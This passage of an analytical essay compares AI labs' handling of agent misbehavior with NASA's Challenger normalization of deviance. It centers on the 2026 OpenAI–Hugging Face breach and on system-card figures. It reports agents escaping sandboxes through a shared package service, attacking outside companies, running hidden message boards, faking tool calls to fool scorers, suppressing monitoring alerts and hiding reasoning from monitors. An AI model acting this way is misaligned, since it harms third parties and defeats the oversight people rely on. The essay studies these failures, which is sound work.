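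The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also gives the example of self-driving cars, which supports a slower kind of iteration. Driving in realistic conditions produced better data, which improved the cars, so they could then drive in harder conditions. But this took more than two decades, because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last.

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, immediately objected to the March 2025 statement. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that it tipped the company toward releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. He also disputed its account of the company's history, writing on X that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each stage. His complaint about the burden of proof resembles what Boisjoly and Lund said about the night before *Challenger*'s launch.

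In October 2026 Brundage went further and said he regretted having helped spread the idea of iterative deployment. In the exchange that followed, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Brundage objected to shipping products with "already-known" flaws, because this speeds up shipping but not learning. He thought the term had given "license to sloppiness". He did not object to learning from experience what can't be learned any other way.

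An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that iterative deployment had been "a massive success". If the industry had now learned that scaling much further was too dangerous, roon argued, it owed that lesson to iterative deployment. No outcome could count against this defense, because it treats a quiet release as evidence that the model was safe and a bad one as a useful lesson. Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, conceded more in his response to David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and had just resigned. Achiam agreed that practices adequate for models of a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents.

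Robinson argued that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" and that those failures were growing as systems became more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

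The dispute depends largely on whether failures will stay small and visible enough to learn from. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that the events of 2026 suggest they will, because agents' misbehavior became public while it was still far from causing serious harm and the agents were bad at hiding their traces. But its article *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* also concludes that known controls would have prevented the July attack, so OpenAI did not need an accident to learn about them. A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog presents a plan for muddling through that explicitly relies on some known technique being able to detect a badly misaligned system before it causes unrecoverable harm. Training against visible symptoms could undermine that detection.

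OpenAI's stated position has since moved closer to that of its critics. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said it requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage, and stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. If it applies these requirements consistently, the burden of proof will lie where Brundage wanted it.

### Telling drift, learning and choice apart

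The most useful evidence would be the complete history of one recurring misbehavior, such as deceiving users, across several models, because drift, learning and deliberate choice should each leave a different record.

| What to examine | Drift | Learning | Deliberate choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for accepting the behavior | Earlier models did it without serious harm | Researchers found the cause and showed that it is contained | Delay would cost more than a danger that staff still describe as real |
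| Baseline | The previous model's rate | A limit written before testing | What rivals have released |
| Checks after a repair | The same tests as before | New tests that training did not use | Staff record the remaining flaw and release the model anyway |
| Response when rivals slow down | Releases continue, because staff see no problem | The pace depends on test results | The developer slows down too |

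The evidence on GPT-6.1 Astra shows how hard it is to fill in such a table from outside. A company that had fully normalized deception would presumably have released the model. But according to Mowshowitz, Altman described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Commercial and safety reasons both favored cancellation, so the decision doesn't show which the company would put first if they conflicted. NASA had also postponed *Challenger*'s launch several times before the accident, so holding back one release does not rule out normalization.

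Barkett and colleagues propose looking for part of this pattern in successive versions of published policies. The reasoning behind each acceptance is in internal records, some of which outsiders may soon see. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed in November 2026 with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on their task, the assessors can examine training data, unreleased models and monitoring systems, and talk to the responsible staff. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months.

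They focus on the models and safeguards, though, not on how managers decide. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so, but readers would still not learn what the employees had said about why they accepted a risk.

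## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI has since published an account, with dates, of what its staff noticed in the weeks before, so this is one of the few AI cases that outsiders can compare with the shuttle records. The main source, OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published in August, gives far more detail about what the agents did than about why staff let them continue.

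### The test and its rules

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI wanted to measure the full extent of its models' abilities, so it ran the test without the safeguards included in the versions customers use. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. A few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

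With the safeguards off, OpenAI depended on the sandbox to contain the agents. They were supposed to have no access to the open internet and no contact with one another. For each task, the agent was instructed to use one specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents could get software packages from Artifactory, an internal service that OpenAI ran so that they would not need the internet. Many agents shared this service, and they used it to get out of the sandbox.

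Those rules applied to the agents, but OpenAI mentions no rule from that time telling staff which kinds of agent misconduct required them to stop a run. It says it is now developing severity levels and triggers for escalation, and it concedes that agents' behavior does not always fit its existing categories of safety or security incident.

### Three signals before the breach

The first signs appeared in training on 8 May, when an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not open. OpenAI had made the task impossible by accident. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking others for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into an improvised message board. OpenAI had given all the agents the same login, so they could do this without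 breaking into anything.

By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI observed both message board activity and forbidden internet access, so some people at the company knew of both kinds of misconduct more than six weeks before the breach. OpenAI doesn't say which team this was, whom it told, or what it decided and why. The misuse of Artifactory continued through June.

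On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the evaluation and found that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems. On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. The staff may have thought the scanning was normal for a test that asks models to attack software, although that would not explain the message board. They also seem to have missed the stolen administrator rights, since responders did not report evidence of them until July.

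The third signal was harder to overlook because the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day, found the unauthorized administrator access, opened a security incident and took the service offline. They then removed the shared login, blocked the route the agents had exploited and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

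The grounds are fairly clear this time, because staff had found a hole and closed it. But the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not yet know about the message board or the significance of the agents' communication. The 27 June responders had found the board eight days before the July investigation.

### The restart, the breach and the disclosure

The repairs held for about a day. Early on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and later that day they built a new message board by a different method. OpenAI notes that the experimental model had gone through training during the weeks when the first board existed and agents could reach the internet through Artifactory. Closing one route did not remove any habits the model had learned from that training.

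Mowshowitz had similarly argued in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that better infrastructure and safeguards would not be enough if models kept improving, and that developers would have to fix the training process itself, which they did not know how to do.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's production systems, collected passwords and keys, and copied four private code repositories. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with cybersecurity tests.

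Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity that staff later linked to ExploitGym. The first steps to stop the test came about five and a half hours after that alert, and in that time agents took control of one of the machines Artifactory ran on. On 20 July, the two companies compared stolen credentials and realized they were probably investigating the same attack.

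OpenAI (2026) disclosed the breach on 21 July as a "security incident during model evaluation". By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the experimental model. In the technical report a month later, it conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

Press coverage went further than that admission. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) presented a statement about responding earlier as a claim about prevention. An earlier response might have prevented the breach, but when staff did respond, on 5 July, their repairs failed almost at once. The article's summary line also gives late May as the date of the decision to let the evaluation run, whereas in OpenAI's chronology the team saw the misconduct in May and on-call staff gave their advice on 27 June.

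OpenAI also claims that the monitoring it has since installed, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI already had such monitoring, but used it mostly on its employees' coding agents, not on research like this. The claim is plausible, but an alert was not enough on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, when staff received one and let the evaluation continue.

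### What training had rewarded

After the breach, OpenAI searched millions of past training and test attempts and found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for the kind of conduct that later led it out of the sandbox.

In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned the reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site with a particular time stamp, but the site had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time. OpenAI says training rewarded that kind of workaround too.

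This probing for unintended tools became more common during one training run. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly flat, but the more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Someone tracking only the total would have missed this increase.

The test itself also put pressure on the agents. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved, and some of those are probably impossible. These unsolved tasks are 22 percent of the test but were 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

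The scoring may have mattered too. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of a *Fortune* article from October, describes an analysis by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two coauthors. They found that an agent received the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating. If a success scores 1 point, a failure scores 0, and cheating has a 10 percent chance of going unnoticed, then cheating averages 0.1 points and admitting defeat scores 0. If getting caught scored −1, cheating would average −0.8. Knox thinks the identical marks were probably one reason for the behavior. But a test score doesn't change a model by itself, so the incentive would matter mainly if the model had learned to pursue scores in training.

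Financiarul describes an experiment in which Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for using known loopholes. The model became more willing to break rules in new simulations. In one simulated cyber exercise, it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the answers.

OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, and that reward hacks are hard to distinguish from acceptable behavior because people sometimes want an agent to take clever shortcuts. Both points are reasonable, but the reward hacks it hasn't observed remain in training, where they can make the next version of the model worse.

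### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported on six days of work at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

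They found that about 1,200 agents had used the new board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. The agents that joined often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, but they went ahead, reasoning that it would help the other agents on the board find a way to cheat.

OpenAI and Hugging Face emphasized the agents' search for the test's solutions as the motive. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. The agents already had a trick that would have earned them a passing score.

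In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had faked tool calls, so that the transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. All the cases found were small trials, but the investigators could not rule out a more skillful forgery that they had missed.

The limits of the investigation matter more than its findings for the question of normalization. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the material the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the events in May, the origins of the behavior in training, the adequacy of the safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation. Nobody outside the company has therefore published an independent check of who knew what in May, or why staff gave the advice they did on 27 June.

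According to a footnote, several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to create unauthorized message boards since at least May. If the researchers knew this at the time, awareness of it went well beyond the one team that OpenAI mentions. But they may equally have learned it in July or August, while reconstructing what had happened.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledged other weaknesses. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it allowed them to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. It removed some context about how the experimental model was trained, but they wrote that the report otherwise omitted nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also wrote that their wish not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators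 affected some of their drafting decisions.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They saw no sign that it lied to them but were not confident they would have noticed.

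### Applying the working test

OpenAI's account describes two decisions in enough detail to try the working test on them.

| Question | 27 June: the evaluation continues | 7 July: testing resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a written standard? | Yes, for the agents | Yes, for the agents |
| Did a known signal depart from it? | Yes, responders had found the message board | Partly, as leaders knew of the break-in but not of the board |
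| Did staff accept it because no harm had followed? | Unknown | No, they believed they had repaired the fault |
| Did they judge it by a new baseline? | No evidence | No evidence, and they reacted more strongly than in June |

Neither decision meets all four conditions, so the public record does not establish normalization of deviance. For several years, NASA's engineers and managers signed papers explaining why O-ring damage was acceptable. OpenAI has published nothing similar for agents that leave their sandbox. The company may never have formally accepted such behavior, or it may not have released the documents. The shutdown of the service on 5 July also suggests that people had not come to see the behavior as normal, since they would then have had less reason to shut it down.

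The short time span is weaker evidence against drift than it looks. Six weeks is brief for an organization that makes decisions in formal reviews before each launch, but an AI developer can run tens of thousands of agents in that time, and staff who saw a recurring oddity every day could get used to it quite quickly.

A failure of information explains more of what happened. An unnamed team learned of the message board in May and the on-call responders learned of it in June, but the responsible leaders still did not know by early July. OpenAI does not suggest that anyone hid it. This looks like structural secrecy, although at NASA the top shuttle officials had heard about the O-ring damage, but only after its seriousness had been explained away.

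How staff classified the problem probably contributed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, which the company has updated since July, says OpenAI at first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. It now attributes the intrusion to models resorting to forbidden strategies when tasks were hard. The classification affects what counts as a repair. Closing the hole in Artifactory is enough if the hole is the only problem, but if the agents search for holes, someone should also ask why they keep searching before the test resumes.

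The best argument for normalization is about cheating in general rather than the message board. OpenAI calls reward hacking a long-standing problem present in all current leading models. Its staff knew that their models cheated, fixed the cases they found and kept training, so one more agent taking a forbidden shortcut might not have seemed urgent to the on-call staff on 27 June. This is a guess, and confirming it would require their messages from that day.

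### California's version

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the incident. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment it knew to be flawed, broke its own internal policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. This account is closer to deliberate risk-taking than to normalization of deviance. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

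The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, without specifying which. Ignoring the signs would be deliberate risk-taking, while missing them would be a failure of information. The public evidence suggests a failure of information among the leaders but does not settle the question for the on-call staff.

The allegations are unproven, and a complaint presents only one side. The state also appears to have had little inside evidence when it filed, since it says OpenAI had answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted communications with outsiders. If the case goes forward, the court may obtain the internal records from May and June that both OpenAI and the outside investigators left out.

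OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since July (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He added that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

### Other cases

The Hugging Face breach was the most severe of many incidents. California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI had disclosed 27 of those incidents by the time of the lawsuit, and that the larger figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. The complaint refers to agents reaching foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. IBTimes UK lists Australian government websites, the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and RubyGems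 (a public library of software code) among the targets.

Other developers have had similar trouble. According to Financiarul, *Fortune* counted more than 100 incidents in which agents from leading labs left their test environments and attacked outside organizations, including US government websites. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of agents from other companies improvising message boards. These reports weaken the claim that the problem comes from OpenAI's culture in particular, since the labs train their models in broadly similar ways. They do not clear OpenAI, because standards can slip across a whole industry, and "every lab has this problem" is the kind of baseline that Barkett and colleagues warn about.

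OpenAI has sometimes stopped work in response to warning signs. Before 11 July, the longest documented halt was the two days it took to repair Artifactory. After the breach, the company shut down the experimental model. Financiarul reports that in the autumn OpenAI also suspended training of its most advanced systems and canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. These later stops were much larger, but they came after agents had harmed another company and the public knew about it.

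A smaller case from September better shows how OpenAI now reacts to an early signal. On 20 September, after the company had strengthened its security, an agent in a training run allegedly escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, as described by IBTimes UK, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. This was an improvement on May, when a sighting led to no known stop, but software can try thousands of things in two hours.

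Detection may become less reliable. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. In November, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

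## Release reports, policy revisions and testimony from AI developers

OpenAI has not published what its staff wrote to one another before the Hugging Face breach, but developers publish a system card with most new models. These cards are the nearest public equivalent of NASA's readiness-review charts, because in them developers report anomalies alongside the decision to release the model. NASA's engineers wrote their charts for colleagues, however, while developers write system cards for customers, regulators and critics, and choose what to include.

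### Attempts to leave the sandbox

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the most measurements. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks most risky requests in cybersecurity and biology, while Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos only to customers it has vetted. Opus and Sonnet are separate models.

*Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), reports that the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05 percent of its training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 percent. Anthropic's monitoring of later models in use found similarly small rates. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that attempts to get around safety filters or network limits made up less than 0.01 percent of monitored responses. A rate of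 0.01 percent would still mean 1,000 such responses in every ten million.

*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes Siren, a test Anthropic built to see what models do when they can escape a sandbox. The model received a routine maintenance task inside one of 26 kinds of deliberately flawed sandbox. Files, passwords or simulated internet services outside the sandbox would help with the task. The instructions hinted at urgency or the need to search, but neither asked nor permitted the model to leave. A second, stronger sandbox enclosed the whole experiment.

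According to the Brazilian report *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (Exame, 2026), Claude Mythos 5 misused the bait in 25.8 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7 percent, and the newest models in between 0.6 and 1.6 percent. Anthropic reported a similar improvement when it released Mythos 5.2 in November. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside a weakened sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026).

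These figures count different things. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5 percent of test runs, and that Anthropic stressed that the model could not have completed those tasks any other way. But in Siren, the newest models reached or tried to reach outside the sandbox in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios. Anthropic counted only the much smaller share in which a model used what it found without reasonable authorization. That distinction is defensible, because testing the sandbox's limits is different from using what is outside them, especially if nobody has told the model to stay inside. But a company could lower its reported rate by narrowing its definition, so readers need all the counts to follow the trend.

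The improvement is still large on every measure that Anthropic has published for several models, which counts against the idea that its staff have grown used to sandbox escapes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) adds that the company had widened its tests to include impossible tasks and scenarios modeled on real incidents. This fits an organization that is learning, since a drifting one would tend to repeat its old tests.

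Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models behave better, though its researchers suspect that training on how to respect boundaries helped. NASA also had repairs that seemed to work, and a few clean flights after each one persuaded people that they understood the booster joint. Anthropic has, however, found instructions that reliably reduce the problem. Telling the model which limits apply, and to stop and report when it lacks permission, cut attempts to reach outside by 68 to 96 percent.

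### Awareness of being tested

The lower rates would mean less if newer models had become better at recognizing a test. cheema (2026) collected Anthropic's figures on this in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Investigators use tools that read a model's internal activity during simulated situations, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a choice it made. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32 percent for Opus 5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2.

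The total rise over about four months was eleven points, though no single step was larger than seven. This resembles the hypothetical part on which inspectors accept a little more wear each time. Under Anthropic's written guidance, Claude may mention that it suspects a test but should behave the same either way. Anthropic released its models knowing that they departed from this standard.

However, Anthropic did not rely on the absence of harm to justify those releases. It acknowledged that test awareness makes the models' real-world behavior harder to predict, and it cited other evidence, including monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing. The answer to the third question of the working test is therefore no, or at least not clearly yes. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much test awareness changes what the model does,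 or in which direction.

Much of the improvement is probably real, not a result of test awareness. If Mythos 5.2 always behaved well when it suspected a test, and otherwise broke out as often as Mythos 5 did, it would have to suspect a test in roughly 92 percent of scenarios to bring the breakout rate down from 39 to 3.1 percent. It suspected one in only 43 percent of cases in a different set of tests. But that figure may be too low for these scenarios, because a badly built sandbox with something useful just outside it may look especially like a test.

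### Cheating and monitoring

The published record on reward hacking is mixed. According to *Section 4a*, Mythos Preview cheated less than all earlier Claude models on coding problems that had no solution. When told not to cheat on tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, it cheated 3.8 percent of the time, compared with 31.6 percent for Opus 4.6. Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the new model was less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But under pressure it was less honest than recent Claude models, more often following instructions to say something it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low.

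Some of this conduct may not break Anthropic's rules, because the company's guidance for Claude permits unintended strategies in faulty training environments. An outsider who counts every exploited loophole as deviance is applying a stricter standard than Anthropic's.

OpenAI has given outsiders less to compare. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, judged that model's alignment similar to its predecessors' and called its system card "stingy" beside Anthropic's. The main change came in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, which was better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring, as Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported the day after OpenAI released the model. Much monitoring relies on a model's written reasoning, so developers may miss more misbehavior if a model can control that reasoning.

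Two days before Astra's release, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which it ranked among the most capable models it had tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. Both companies disclosed the problem and went ahead with the release. This is probably the most worrying anomaly in the system cards to get used to, because it makes the others harder to find.

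The main counterevidence is OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra later that month over deception and acting without permission. OpenAI had accepted a decline in how well staff could monitor a model but rejected a decline in how honestly a model dealt with people. Customers notice that a model lies to them much sooner than they notice that staff cannot easily monitor it. Two decisions are too few to show a policy, but they suggest that OpenAI may hold more firmly to standards that are commercially useful.

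| Model | What the developer reported | Limit announced beforehand | Disposition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Jun 2026) | Used outside resources in 39% of weakened-sandbox scenarios | None reported | Rated misalignment risk "very low" | Released |
| Claude Opus 5 (Jul 2026) | Test awareness affected a choice in 32% of transcripts | None reported | Rated risk "very low" | Released |
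| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Sep 2026) | Outside resources 21%, test awareness 35% | None reported | Rated risk "low", up from "very low" | Released |
| GPT-6 Astra (Sep 2026) | Better at avoiding monitoring | None reported | Disclosed the problem | Released |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Sep 2026) | Outside resources 3.3%, test awareness 36% | None reported | Kept the rating at "low" | Released |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (Sep 2026) | More deceptive, readier to act without permission | None reported | Rejected the model | Canceled |
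| Claude Mythos 5.2 (Nov 2026) | Outside resources 3.1%, test awareness 43% | None reported | Kept the rating at "low" | Released |

Anthropic published this comparison of sandbox rates in November, so the people who approved Mythos 5 in June may not have had the 39 percent figure. The third column matters more, because without a limit, any model that does slightly better than the last one looks acceptable.

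### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also rates the overall risk that a misaligned model causes catastrophic harm. In February 2026, it rated the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 "Very low but not negligible". After Mythos Preview, it rated the risk very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*. Anthropic repeated that wording for Opus 5 in July. It kept comparing each new model with those before Mythos Preview, rather than with the previous release.

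Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low" in a risk report in August 2026 and gave Mythos 5.1 the new rating on 1 September. It cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low" three weeks later, as did the card for Mythos 5.2 in November.

Anthropic raised its own estimate of the danger, which a company that had normalized misbehavior would be unlikely to do, but it still released Mythos 5.1 with the new rating. In 1982, managers at NASA's Marshall center gave the booster joint a more serious rating, and the shuttle kept flying under a waiver. NASA's new rating did at least trigger a rule that required someone to sign the waiver. It is unclear whether any rule at Anthropic depends on the difference between "very low" and "low", or which rating would stop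 a release.

The incidents behind the change had come to light partly by accident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the company searched its own records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the open internet.

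Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it, and staff found it in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. When it rated Opus 4.6 in February, it did not know that an early version had already broken into someone else's system, because nobody had looked for evidence of this.

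Anthropic called the models' conduct in these cases misaligned but "narrow in scope" because they kept trying to solve the exercise they had been given. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. When researchers edited the transcript to make the real-world setting plainer, the model still attacked. "Narrow in scope" could become a label that makes each new case seem familiar, as "in-family" did for shuttle foam. That has not happened so far, since Anthropic raised its risk rating after finding the incidents.

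Anthropic's argument for its rating carries a similar danger. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight main claims that in effect form a safety case. One of four arguments for the third claim is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. This is an inference from past success, but the other arguments include the results of an alignment assessment. Anthropic also lists the limits of its case, including that test awareness may be more common than it believes.

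For each new model, Anthropic then describes only what has changed since the last full argument. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz likes this method but fears it will keep old arguments in use for too long, "as each marginal change is written off". For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic acknowledged that the model's greater capabilities had weakened several supporting claims, but judged that the conclusion survived because it had more support than it needed. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed. But an argument can lose a little of its spare support with each release, and people who review only the latest change may not notice when none is left.

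### Counting incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a public list of cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It had 44 entries after METR's 2026 study of AI use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In 25, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that might have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent managed to disable a monitor or erase its traces, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case if the companies had applied it.

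METR's list of 44 cases is little evidence of how often agents misbehave. METR took 18 cases from its own tests, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 solutions in which it had found cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, and two came from companies that shared them anonymously. Of the public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. This sevenfold difference may mostly reflect how much each company publishes, since a company can lower its count by reporting less.

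METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly could have started small unauthorized operations, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. METR says that, to get access to the companies, it let participants withdraw silently and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also used Claude Opus 4.7 to place each incident within its tier of severity, although seven of the incidents involved Opus 4.7 itself.

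Mills reported a much larger figure, tens of thousands of cases under review at OpenAI and Anthropic, based on unnamed sources. It includes failed as well as successful attempts, and some cases come from tests designed to provoke misbehavior. Most had caused no known real-world harm. Mills' sources pointed out that the companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. At Opus 5.5's rate of 1.5 percent, about 1.3 million runs would produce 20,000 escape attempts, and more testing would raise the number even if the model did not change.

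A large count may make a company more likely to accept misbehavior, though it does not show that the company already does. Vaughan found that people took some O-ring warnings less seriously because they were so frequent. Nobody can investigate 20,000 cases as carefully as Thiokol's engineers investigated one damaged ring, so someone has to decide which kinds of case to accept without close investigation. That decision sets a working standard even if nobody writes it down.

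### Revisions to the safety frameworks

Barkett and colleagues propose studying successive versions of companies' safety frameworks to tell learning from drift. If companies are learning, changes should follow new safety findings, and thresholds should become stricter or better defined. If standards are drifting, changes should follow competitors' moves, and the language should become more permissive.

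OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from 2023. The April 2025 revision added a clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Barkett and colleagues cite an analysis by Sam Coggins and others, which concluded that the 2025 framework "does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices".

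Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, also first published in 2023, requires stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASL), as models become more capable. The company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were not ready. By late 2025 the levels were becoming hard to apply. Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Opus 4.5* that keeping that model at ASL-3 had been a "non-trivial decision". He wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic had made the right decision about the next model but that its process was breaking down.

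Version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, dropped the promise. Semafor reported, under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In return, Anthropic committed to publishing regular risk reports and safety roadmaps. The August risk report, which explains the higher rating, is a result of that commitment.

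After July 2026, the changes reversed direction. On 16 September, OpenAI said it would report and investigate misalignment, according to Mother Jones. The training run in which an agent contacted an outside chatbot came four days later. An automatic "kill switch" failed to stop it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. OpenAI then suspended training of its most capable models until it was confident it had better safeguards. In November, it announced every model would need a safety review before moving to its next stage.

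| Change | Direction | What came before or prompted it | Reading under the test |
|---|---|---|---|
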